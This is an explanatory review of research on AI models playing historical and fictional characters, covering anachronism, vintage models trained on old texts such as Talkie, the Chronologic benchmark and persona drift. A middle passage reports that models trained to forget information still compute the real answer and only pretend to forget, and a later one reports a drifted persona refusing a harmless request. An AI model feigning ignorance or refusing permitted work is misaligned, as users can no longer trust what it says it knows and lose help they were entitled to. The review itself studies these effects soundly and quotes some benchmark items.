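GPT-5.5 rarely portrayed Shakespeare as charging a phone, but on questions about modern people it nearly always picked an answer after denying that it knew them. It chose the true answer in 519 of about 640 such cases, revealing what it knew. GPT-4o chose the true answer in only 60 of roughly 570 cases, fewer than expected from picking at random among the four options.

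The difference between GPT-5.5's two scores may come partly from the wording of the questions. The smartphone question is about the character's own life, so a model has to keep the character in mind. "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" is an ordinary quiz question, and a multiple-choice format encourages the model to pick the factually correct answer. In conversation, the same model playing Shakespeare might reply that he has never heard of her. Han and colleagues plan to test open conversation next.

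A character based on a real person should also not know what happened after that person's death. Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Concept Incongruence* that models playing dead historical figures often failed to decline questions about the years after the death. They traced this to the models' internal representations, which did not reliably encode whether the character was dead in a given year. Role-play also shifted the models' internal representation of time, and they answered less accurately than they did without a role.

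### Why ignorance is hard to act

Chronologic, the test of historical prose from 1831 to 1930, has 62 questions that nobody could have answered at the time. In one, the model must answer from the perspective of *Radio up to the Minute*, John R. Nilson's 1924 textbook for hobbyists: "What was the primary advantage of the ferrite rod antenna?" The right answer is "insufficient information", because this antenna, a coil around a magnetic rod, did not exist until the 1940s. The wrong answers include two of its real advantages, compactness and sensitivity.

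Nilson would not have needed to work that out, because the name would have meant nothing to him. A modern model recognises the name, so to answer correctly it has to recall when the antenna appeared, compare that date with 1924 and withhold everything else it has learned on the subject. It needs this later information to decide what to leave out, and without the antenna's date it would have no reason for withholding the rest.

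Some evidence suggests that withheld knowledge remains active inside a model. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) trained models to "forget" particular information on request, then examined their layers, the successive stages of calculation that lead to each word. The models were still on track to give the real answer until the last layer, where they switched to saying that they had forgotten. The paper describes this as pretending to forget.

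Leading models now handle Chronologic's unanswerable questions well. Underwood and colleagues report one score for all 234 knowledge questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1, so it lost marks equivalent to about nine questions. Even if it lost all those marks on the 62 unanswerable questions, it still got about 53 of the 62 right.

However, the instructions make this easier by advising models to reply "insufficient information" if nobody in the stated context could have answered. This warns them that such questions may come up and supplies the reply. A convincing Nilson would need a different reply, because "insufficient information" is an examiner's phrase. In an invented example, he might say, "Ferrite? The steel men use that word for soft iron, but I never heard of anyone making an antenna with it. Do you mean a loop?" Metallurgists already used the word that way, so this Nilson misunderstands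 the question as a man of 1924 might. Chronologic doesn't test whether a model can produce such a misunderstanding.

Models without a ready-made phrase tend to explain their ignorance. In the 2025 study of anachronism, Underwood and colleagues found disclaimers such as "I am not familiar with x as of 1914" in as many as 20 percent of outputs, depending on the model. People don't normally date their own ignorance. Writers in 1914 did use "not yet known" about open questions, and one could have written that the cause of cancer was not yet known. But "it is not yet known that smoking causes lung cancer" includes the answer, so only someone from a later time could write it.

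### Telling a model to forget

Instead of describing a character, a user can tell the model to assume that its knowledge ends on a certain date. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with a model trained on old texts, argues that this instruction does not reliably remove later knowledge, and that it works least well when a later event affects the answer but is not the subject of the question.

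Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, measured exactly this. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B an earlier cutoff date and asked three sorts of question:

- **Facts.** Who is the US president, if the model's knowledge ends in 2022? The instruction worked in about 82.5 percent of cases.
- **Word meanings.** What does "TikTok" mean, with a cutoff around 2010? It worked in about 70 percent, although any shift towards the older meaning (here, the ticking of a clock) counted as success.
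- **Consequences.** In what year will the Tokyo Olympics take place, with a cutoff in 2018? The answer should be 2020, because nobody in 2018 could foresee the pandemic that delayed the Games until 2021. The instruction worked in only about 19 percent.

The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to recognize that the answer it learned depends on a later event. Reasoning models did better here, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 70 percent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time.

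Asking an ordinary model to reason can have the opposite effect. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a filtered set of the same questions, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. GPT-4o got 50.5 percent of the consequence questions right with a plain cutoff instruction, but only 25.1 percent when told to think step by step. The researchers suspect that the longer reasoning introduced later events. When they had GPT-4o first restate its cutoff in one short sentence and then recall a relevant fact from before that date, it got 66.4 percent.

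They also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether events from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century had ever occurred. When the cutoff was the year of the event, the right answer was no, and the model gave it 67 percent of the time with the plain instruction. Moving the cutoff nine years earlier raised this to 75 percent, and the two recall steps raised it to about 90 percent with either cutoff. A longer gap seems to help a little, though nine years is short compared with the gap back to 1884.

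### Knowledge that never appears in the answer

A model might obey a cutoff in everything it writes and still benefit from what it knows. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having nine models estimate the probability of events. About 200 of the questions were settled before any model's training data ended, and about 275 were settled after every model's training data ended. The models were told to use only what people knew before January 2023. If they could do so, they should have forecast both groups equally well.

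Li and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent for something that happened scores 0.04, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. The instruction removed 48 percent of the models' advantage on the older questions. On business questions it removed 91 percent, but on politics and geopolitics it removed only 33 percent, perhaps because training data contains so much about elections and wars.

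The newer questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions about events after both models' training data ended, so DeepSeek's lead probably came from outcomes it had memorized in training.

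The written reasoning rarely showed this, since more than 98 percent of it contained no references to anything after the cutoff. The reasoning models' explanations had the fewest such references, but these models kept a larger advantage than the others (0.086 compared with 0.064). This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' result, because their test measured only whether the model switched to the earlier answer, while a Brier score also reflects slight overconfidence.

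The hardest failure to detect in a historical character is hindsight that affects its opinions without adding facts from the future. A simulated Londoner in the spring of 1914, asked whether a European war is coming, may be gloomier than most of his neighbours were without mentioning anything that hadn't happened yet. A single answer can't show this, since some Londoners did expect a war. A historian would have to compare many simulated answers with what people wrote at the time.

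### Leaving the facts out

In games, designers often give a model the secrets of a scene and ask it to play someone who doesn't know them. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 such scenes. In one, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse, within earshot of a character who doesn't know the language. A companion then asks the character what the men were talking about. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place, which makes it possible to subtract lucky guesses:

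net use = share of replies naming the scene's own secret − share naming the twin's secret.

Among 11 models with openly available weights, net use averaged 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 for speech out of earshot. When asked outside the role, most of these models correctly stated what the character could perceive. In one reply, the character claimed not to understand the speech but still gave its topic: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

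Five of the six commercial models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed at or below 9 points. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 26 points for the unknown language, but only 3 with more reasoning. But good behaviour could depend on trivial details. In another set of scenes, changing the prompt's format and wording raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points.

Giving the model only what the character could see, hear and understand stopped the leak. A game designer can do this because the secrets are in the prompt, but information about antibiotics can't be withheld from the shopkeeper of 1884 in the same way, because it is in the model's weights. Keeping it out would require a model trained only on texts from 1884 or earlier.

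Museums have to decide how much a historical character may improvise. *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025) describes a pilot in which strict safeguards against misinformation threatened to make the conversation dull. The pilot's designers suggest having chatbots speak for both sides in a conflict between workers and factory owners, and inviting visitors to question the chatbots' claims.

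*If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) recommends more safeguards the closer a conversation comes to historical reality. One of its prototypes, a Viking sorceress, recites a prophecy and prints it for the visitor, a role with few opportunities for factual error. A chatbot could also be deliberately unreliable, to teach visitors that every account of the past is uncertain. But a model's answers vary so much that it may fail to make its unreliability clear while staying in character.

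## Does training on old texts cure the anachronism?

A model that has never read about antibiotics can't recommend against them in 1884. This is the reasoning behind vintage language models, which are pre-trained only on texts from before a chosen date. GPT-1914, the small model that wrote good period prose but poor arguments, was an early example. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present the largest one they know of. Talkie has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because later texts may still be under US copyright, and used only English so that they could check the texts themselves.

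Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of this text comes from scanned pages transcribed by software. Such programs make many mistakes with old print. In one copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "everything" became "everytliinff". Levine and colleagues trained models on machine and human transcriptions of the same old texts. With equal computing power, the models trained on machine transcriptions reached 30 percent of the performance of those trained on human ones, and about 70 percent after a simple automatic clean-up of the text. Newer programs based on modern language models transcribe the pages more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts that aren't on the page.

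### Later texts that slip in

Modern text can get into a collection of old books when a library catalogue misdates a book or a modern editor has added an introduction and footnotes. Levine and colleagues used a program to remove documents containing telltale word sequences, but it missed some. An earlier version of Talkie, with 7 billion weights, named Franklin Roosevelt when asked who was US president in 1936 and listed three of his laws, two with the wrong date. The 13-billion-weight version also has a little information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

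In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced some leaks of later knowledge to likely sources. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913, nearly 98 percent of them from Harvard Library's books. The researchers removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notices, but the model's output still included the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The likely source is *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. The catalogue had given its later volumes the date of the first. An earlier version of TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because later volumes of the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789, were misdated in the same way.

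To see how common such leaks are, Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Talkie's chat version gave some correct detail, beyond what the question contained, for 53.3 percent of the events before its cutoff and 0.9 percent of those after it. For one chat version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3 and 0.6 percent. Leaks therefore seldom show up in answers. But a model that can't recall most of the events it should know about will also fail to recall most of what has leaked, so the low figures don't prove that the training texts contain nothing from after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues add that attitudes from after 1913 could also leak in and would be hard to detect.

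### Learning to converse

After pre-training, Talkie could only continue a text. The usual training dialogues would have taught it modern facts and the manners of a modern chatbot, so Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias. An entry in a letter-writing guide can become a request for a letter of condolence followed by the letter.

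The next two stages relied on modern models. In the first, Talkie answered a range of artificial requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and the training made Talkie more likely to give the kind of answer Sonnet preferred. Sonnet's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In the second, Claude Opus 4.6 held conversations with Talkie, and the team trained Talkie further on a selection of them.

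A judge can change a model's style without writing any of its answers, because training rewards the replies that the judge scores highly. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version of Talkie wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common in web articles and chatbot replies. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes Talkie's behaviour less true to its period, and hope to use vintage models as judges. Willison (2026), a software developer interested in models that avoid copyrighted data, says the chat version "isn't entirely pure". He notes that Mr. Chatterbox, a much smaller Victorian model, also learned to chat from conversations generated by modern models.

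Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. Each answer in its chat training could contain only words from the old passage it was based on, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou". A program threw out any answer that broke the rule. Claude Opus wrote questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. TypewriterLM learned from these to write its own questions, which added 287,860 question-and-answer pairs after a modern model filtered out the incoherent ones.

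Under this rule, modern models still influence the questions and the choice of examples, but they have much less influence on the wording of the answers. The rule can't guarantee old meanings, since a word such as "virus" is spelled the same in its old and new senses. It doesn't seem to have reduced the model's ability much. GPT-4o-mini judged the TypewriterLM version trained on the smaller set against GPT-1900, a model with a 1900 cutoff that had learned from freely written modern answers, and rated TypewriterLM better 46.5 percent of the time. However, TypewriterLM has more than twice as many weights, and a modern judge may favour modern-sounding replies.

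### What the models expect before and after the cutoff

Luo and colleagues also checked the cutoffs without asking for answers. They took descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, each with its year, and calculated how probable each model found the wording:

bits per byte = −ln P(description) / (ln 2 × length in bytes).

In plain English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark. Each additional bit halves the probability the model assigns to the whole description. For an 80-character description, TypewriterLM's averages correspond to about 99 bits for an event before 1914 and 128 bits for a later one. The results are for the models before chat training, except for Llama and the two smallest.

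| Model | Weights (billions) | Cutoff | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| Talkie | 13 | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

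All the vintage models find later events less probable. Llama, the modern model, shows no such rise across the twentieth century, so the later events aren't simply harder to predict. (Its own "after" figure rests on only 38 events.)

The ratio doesn't measure how clean a model's training texts were. TimeCapsule has the lowest ratio because it assigns a low probability even to events before 1875, and in the recall test it couldn't give both the year and a correct detail for any of them. A few leaked facts can also fail to show up in an average. In a similar test on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, Levine and colleagues found that Talkie's figures rose after 1930, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

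Other projects have made different compromises between the cutoff and the amount of text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models trained on texts from before 1918, reports that the Ranke-4B models have 4 billion weights, 80 billion training tokens and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes building a model with 340 million weights and a cutoff of 1900 for about $80.

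### Two opposite results

Chronologic, the test of English from 1831 to 1930, ranks Talkie first or far behind, depending on how the answers are scored. In likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing. A program calculates how probable the model finds the authentic answer and three to seven false ones, and counts the question as right if the authentic answer comes out highest. This only works for models whose probabilities are open to inspection, which rules out most commercial ones. Underwood and colleagues report these percentages:

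| Model | Missing text | Generation | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie, chat | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| Talkie's modern twin, base | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on old books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

The modern twin is the best comparison, because Levine and colleagues gave it the same design and amount of computing as Talkie but trained it on web pages. Talkie's base model scores higher than the twin in every column. Still, 24.9 percent is a low score for generation, since guessing would get between an eighth and a quarter of the questions right when only one answer is authentic.

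The order changes in free generation, where the models write their own answers. A positive date error again means the prose sounds too modern.

| Model | Missing text | Generation | Knowledge | Date error (years) | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| Talkie, chat | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 84.2 | 5.4 |
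| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 | 28.7 |

Talkie's chat version scores 32.9 for generation, less than half of GPT-5.6's 71.7. It leads GPT-4o by about 7 points, less than the 11 that Underwood and colleagues require for a significant difference.

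One of the questions with missing text shows how the same model can do so well in one test and so badly in the other. It comes from W. A. Hirst's *Argentina* (1910), which suggests that France might gain some advantage there as head of the "Latin race". The question then has a marker for a "missing clause revising an implied expectation". Hirst's clause was "but wherever there are women and luxury there will French trade flourish", and he went on to praise French machinery.

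In likelihood scoring, Talkie only has to assign Hirst's clause a higher probability than the false ones. Its training on thousands of similar books helps, because answers of this length differ in style as well as content. Modern models can also do worse than guessing because they assign a low probability to the real answer's style. In free generation, Talkie has to interpret the marker, infer where the argument is going and write a clause that fits. Nothing in an old letter-writing guide resembles that instruction. Free generation also scores style separately, so Talkie gets little credit for sounding like 1910 if its clause makes no sense.

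Talkie therefore comes closer to the reliable probabilities a historian needs than the modern models in the likelihood test do. GPT-5.6 is closer than Talkie to what a teacher needs, which is one good answer at a time.

### A century of texts has no present day

Even Talkie's style misses its target date by an average of 12.6 years. Underwood and colleagues point out that a 1930 cutoff doesn't teach a model to distinguish the 1840s from the 1920s. More books were also published towards the end of the period, so Talkie probably learned from more late prose than early prose.

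The historian Benjamin Breen tried out Talkie before its release and describes the problem in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* He asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. Asked for the current US president, it might name Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930. Another time it named James Buchanan and gave Abraham Lincoln as his successor, which implies a date around 1860. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that Talkie has no system prompt to give it a date, and David Duvenaud, one of its makers, says it can't work out its own cutoff.

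The mixture of speakers described earlier explains this. A vintage model can imitate fewer speakers than a modern one, but they still come from many decades, and a question such as "what year is it?" does little to narrow them down. More context in the prompt narrows them further. Breen got Tennyson-like verse from Talkie with a prompt that capitalised "Discoveries", and something closer to the 1920s with a more modern prompt.

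TypewriterLM also mixes periods. When Luo and colleagues asked it what a coach was, it described a vehicle drawn by two horses, but it defined a wheel as "a circular disk, revolved by a locomotive".

The chat training itself changes the voice. Breen finds that Talkie's base model contains a lot of knowledge about the 1920s, but its chat version sounds more like genteel late Victorian conversation, as do the etiquette manuals it was trained on. He suggests training the same base model on court records, apothecaries' manuals or railway incident reports instead, to get quite different voices.

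A model with a cutoff of 1913 or 1930 could still have the invented shopkeeper of 1884 blame a virus for the boy's cough, because scientists discovered viruses in the 1890s and the model's training text probably mentions them. A cutoff of 1884 would prevent this mistake but leave less text for training. TimeCapsule, with its cutoff of 1875, has no training text about these discoveries, but it can hardly answer a question.

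### Fine-tuning a modern model

Fine-tuning is a compromise that changes a modern model's style with a small amount of old text and keeps most of its abilities. A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had already produced convincing period prose in 2025. For Chronologic, Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned the much stronger GPT-4.1 on 340 questions and answers drawn from 160 books, 16 from each decade between 1831 and 1930.

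Training had a large effect on style. Authenticity rose from 11.9 to 88.4, and the average date error fell from 27.5 years to 2.9. The generation score rose from 44.0 to 53.8, just short of statistical significance. But the score for missing text fell from 65.6 to 38.9, and the knowledge score fell from 68.9 to 62.7. The training set included questions of both kinds, so the model had seen the format. Perhaps it learned to produce phrases that sound right for the period at the expense of checking whether they fit the argument, though nobody has tested this.

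Qwen 2.5 7B is further evidence that a model can learn style from little data. Its fine-tuning used 14.6 million tokens from 119 books, less than a ten-thousandth of Talkie's training data. Fine-tuning raised its likelihood score for missing text from 8.6 to 36.2 percent, close to Talkie's, but its knowledge score fell slightly.

Fine-tuning also doesn't remove what a model knows about later times, so a model fine-tuned to sound like a Victorian shopkeeper could still explain antibiotics. With only a prompt, GPT-5.6 sounds less authentic than the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, but it scores 18 points higher for generation.

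### Is ignorance or reflection the better guide?

Yakura and colleagues distrust telling a model to forget what it knows, and argue instead for models that were never trained on later texts. They don't regard these vintage models as substitutes for people from the past, and they set conditions for using them in research. One condition is that the cutoff date must hold in the version people talk to. This is harder to guarantee for Talkie because its chat training used Claude, a model trained on modern text.

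Yakura and colleagues had 240 people chat with either Talkie or GPT-5.5, then predict how that chatbot would judge morally disputed situations. Those who chatted with Talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. But GPT-5.5 served as a contemporary AI, so the experiment didn't test whether Talkie would work better than a modern model playing someone from 1930.

Even a model with no modern knowledge to suppress doesn't always respond to an unfamiliar term as a person would. Willison asked Talkie for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. SVG is a modern format for computer images, and someone from 1930 would presumably have asked what the letters meant. Talkie replied that "an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle was generated in 1860" and described the bird on its saddle, with no sign that the term was unfamiliar.

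Underwood and colleagues expect the first believable historical chatbots to come from more "self-conscious reflection" rather than from keeping models naive. They cite the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that we understand the past by bringing its outlook into contact with our own, and can't recover it untouched. Even a vintage model has to do some of this, because its users ask modern questions. On this view, knowing what changed after 1884 helps a model identify which of its assumptions the shopkeeper wouldn't have shared. Breen is more sceptical about modern models. He says that one told to act like Lincoln remains "a 2026 chatbot", although he also doubts that a vintage model could reveal Lincoln's private thoughts.

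The informed models score higher on Chronologic, but that doesn't settle the question, because GPT-5.6 is far more capable than Talkie. Talkie's chat version beats the modern Qwen 2.5 72B at generation, 32.9 to 20.2, with less than a fifth as many weights. Training on old texts may therefore give a model an advantage over other weaker models, but not enough to make up for the leading models' greater general ability. A fair test would need a vintage model as capable as GPT-5.6, and there may never be enough old text to train one. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as good as the original 2022 ChatGPT.

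Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) object in *The Archive is Not a Toy* that Talkie presents the views of well-off white men as those of 1930, because such men dominated the printed English it was trained on. Neither approach corrects this. When the critics asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, its reply was a refusal and an argument for segregation. Many white Americans of the time would have agreed, so a model that never gave such an answer would also be misleading. But a Black newspaper editor of 1930 would have answered very differently, and a casual user can't tell from one reply whose opinion it is.

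After Talkie's release, the team added a filter that hides such replies behind a warning that they may be inappropriate. Polay and colleagues would prefer a warning that the reply gives, at best, a narrow view of the past. They also want the team to publish the training texts and design future models with archivists and historians. Willison reports that Levine has promised to share the texts if possible, or at least the programs needed to collect them again.

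## Does the character hold in long conversations and in its choices?

Most of the tests so far judge one answer at a time. But a novelist developing a character, or a pupil questioning a chatbot playing Socrates, may exchange dozens of messages with it, and the requested voice tends to fade. A character can also sound right throughout and still make the choices the assistant would have made.

### How researchers measure drift

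Researchers call this fading "persona drift". *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured it in two models that are now very old, Meta's Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5. Two copies of the same model talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One might be told to always reply in French, and the other to respond with lots of joy.

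Afterwards they went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the model answer again. A program then estimated how likely it was that the answer was in French. Because the question is the same at every round, a falling score can't come from harder questions. The test also doesn't disturb the conversation.

In a test of 200 conversations, Llama 2 followed its own prompt less and less as the conversations went on. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, although it had seen only the partner's messages.

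### Why the first instruction might lose influence

When a model computes the next token, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share is the sum of the weights on its tokens. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would have a share of 10 percent in a conversation totaling 1,000 tokens and 2 percent in one totaling 5,000.

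The share fell differently in a smaller Llama 2 model. It stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Li and colleagues suggest that the other speaker's text causes most of the drop, because it contains material unlike anything in the prompt.

To test the idea, they raised the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. Llama 2 then followed its prompt more closely but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. This is evidence that attention is one cause of drift, but repeating the system prompt also helped, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism explains drift in current models.

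Another possible cause is imitation. Once a few replies have slipped into the default assistant voice, they serve as examples for the next one.

### Do newer models still drift?

*Persistent Personas* tested seven models from 2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*. An interviewer asked the characters about themselves in half of the conversations, and in the rest they received ordinary requests from real chatbot users, such as requests for recipes or travel plans.

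The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined over the conversations, and did so faster when the user asked for ordinary help. The replies became more like those of the same model with no character. By the end, a program that searches for distinctive word patterns found 41 percent fewer differences between the two sets of replies. When asked about crack cocaine after 102 rounds of interview, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, said it was "programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant", and after 102 rounds of ordinary requests it explained the drug's effects and dangers as an assistant would.

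The conversations fitted easily into the models' context windows, the amount of text they can take in at once, so the models could still read the character descriptions. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted. Few users would see the full effect, since the test conversations were longer than 99.99 percent of the real conversations in WildChat, a large collection.

The character faded in much shorter conversations when Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested 2026 models in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. Each student gave 14 replies. After every two, four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3 without seeing the persona. With no reminders, the average total symptom score fell from 27.5 to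 7.6 out of 54.

The researchers also tried adding a temporary message before some of the replies.

| Message | Average total at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6 |
| A two-sentence reminder of the persona | 10.6–10.9 |
| The whole persona again | 12.9–13.2 |
| An instruction about the particular symptoms that had changed | 18.9 |

Each message applied to one reply and then disappeared from the context. When the researchers repeated the whole persona on a fixed schedule, the score rose slightly after each repetition and fell by about five points when they did not repeat it. The specific instructions worked best because another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its initial behaviour and identified what was missing. Even so, the students lost more than a quarter of their initial score.

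Some of the decline may be normal, because a real student with ADHD wouldn't show every symptom every few sentences. Leins and colleagues had no human conversations for comparison.

A chatbot may still describe its character consistently after it has stopped behaving like that character. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), simulated students with strong ADHD kept describing themselves consistently while their behaviour drifted in unscripted conversation. Their behaviour drifted very little in scripted conversations with task-relevant prompts, probably because those prompts gave them repeated chances to show the traits. Asking a chatbot about its character is therefore a poor test of whether the character has held, because the question itself prompts the chatbot to show it.

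Training can help a model stay in character for longer. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), small models rewarded for staying consistent over a whole dialogue kept closer to the persona than models that had only learned from examples. In *Point of Order* (2025), which simulated civic meetings, fine-tuning on the speakers reduced average drift from 0.128 to 0.080 on a measure of how recognisable each speaker was. Some of the fine-tuned speakers became more recognisable as the meeting went on, because the growing context looked more and more like their training data.

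### What triggers a slip

The best evidence is on **sensitive subjects**. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a sarcastic voice, a cold voice or no special voice, and sent each the same 100 scripts, each containing 100 user messages. A judge model scored every reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as rudeness and empathy. The researchers then measured how far each reply was from the same model's default reply to the same message.

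The sarcastic voice moved 0.67 points closer to the default over a conversation about entertainment, but 1.55 points closer over one about finance, medicine or mental health. The cold voice moved 0.29 points closer for entertainment and 0.62 for the other subjects. Sarcasm almost disappeared in some models and hardly changed in others. Its average distance from the default fell from 2.84 to 1.12 for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 3.80 to 3.65 for Gemini. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so nobody objected to the sarcasm or asked for more of it.

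A character may also start refusing questions it answered earlier. In *Persistent Personas*, Gemma 3 27B played the witch Mary Sibley and, at the start of a conversation, gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show. After 102 rounds, it refused, even though the request was harmless.

A long coding session can change a chatbot's voice, but the evidence is about the default assistant voice rather than a dialect or historical voice. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used real programming sessions, some thousands of steps long. They copied a session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. In a fresh chat, a model might say that it has no preferences. After hours of coding, it might choose Python and explain why.

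In a comparison based on one long session, 17 of 23 models sounded less like an assistant after the session than after meaningless filler of the same length, by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Text from unrelated or shuffled sessions had a similar effect, and the change had often appeared by the earliest point measured. So the kind of text matters as well as its length. But none of these models had been given a character to play, and they drifted away from their default assistant voice, whereas requested characters usually drift towards it. The comparison did not test whether a model playing a pirate drops the dialect when it has to debug a program.

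*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites research in which models drifted most from their default voice when they discussed their own nature or talked with vulnerable users.

None of these studies tested mathematics or a change of language partway through a conversation. Li and colleagues mention that text in a new language could speed up the loss of attention, but only in a theoretical appendix. They didn't test how long a regional dialect lasts either. The sarcastic voice may be a poor guide to that, because a model can stop being rude for reasons that don't apply to dropping "is" or "are".

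### Replaying forty stories

Drift makes a character's choices hard to study, because a timid decision could mean only that the model has stopped playing the character. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by including the full character description in every prompt.

They took 20 English short stories and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, and cut each off 50 to 70 percent of the way through. A model turned the remaining text into descriptions of the setting and the main characters, including their traits, relationships, secrets and goals. In each replay, one of six models played all the main characters from that point on: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6 or Qwen3.7-Plus. Other models worked out the consequences of each action and played the minor characters, but nobody directed the plot. A replay ended when the conflict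 was resolved, every goal was settled or the story came to a standstill.

The 240 replays contained 3,846 moments at which a character made a choice with consequences. At each one, the researchers removed the character's personality and had the same model choose again, with only the name, the location, factual memories and the story so far. A judge model sorted every action by how hard the character pushed:

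- **Yield:** the character gives way.
- **Hold:** the character waits or stays put.
- **Press:** the character keeps pursuing the goal.
- **Oppose:** the character openly resists someone.
- **Cross:** the character crosses a line, for example by force, threats, theft or deception.

The judge also read the character description and the situation, without the action, and decided which level the character called for. It could add a neighbouring level if the description clearly supported it. With I for the acceptable levels, y for the level of the actual action and y₀ for the level without the personality, the two main measures are

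adherence = P(y is in I)

efficacy = P(y is in I, and y₀ ≠ y).

Adherence is high when characters act as they should. Efficacy counts only the cases in which the personality also made a difference.

In one story, a town has pumped its lake dry, and a shopkeeper's daughter called Sela is following a woman whose touch produces water. Given Sela's personality, the model investigates and confronts people, whereas without it the model tends to wait or approach cautiously. Choosing to investigate therefore counts towards both measures. It would count only towards adherence if the model made the same choice without the personality.

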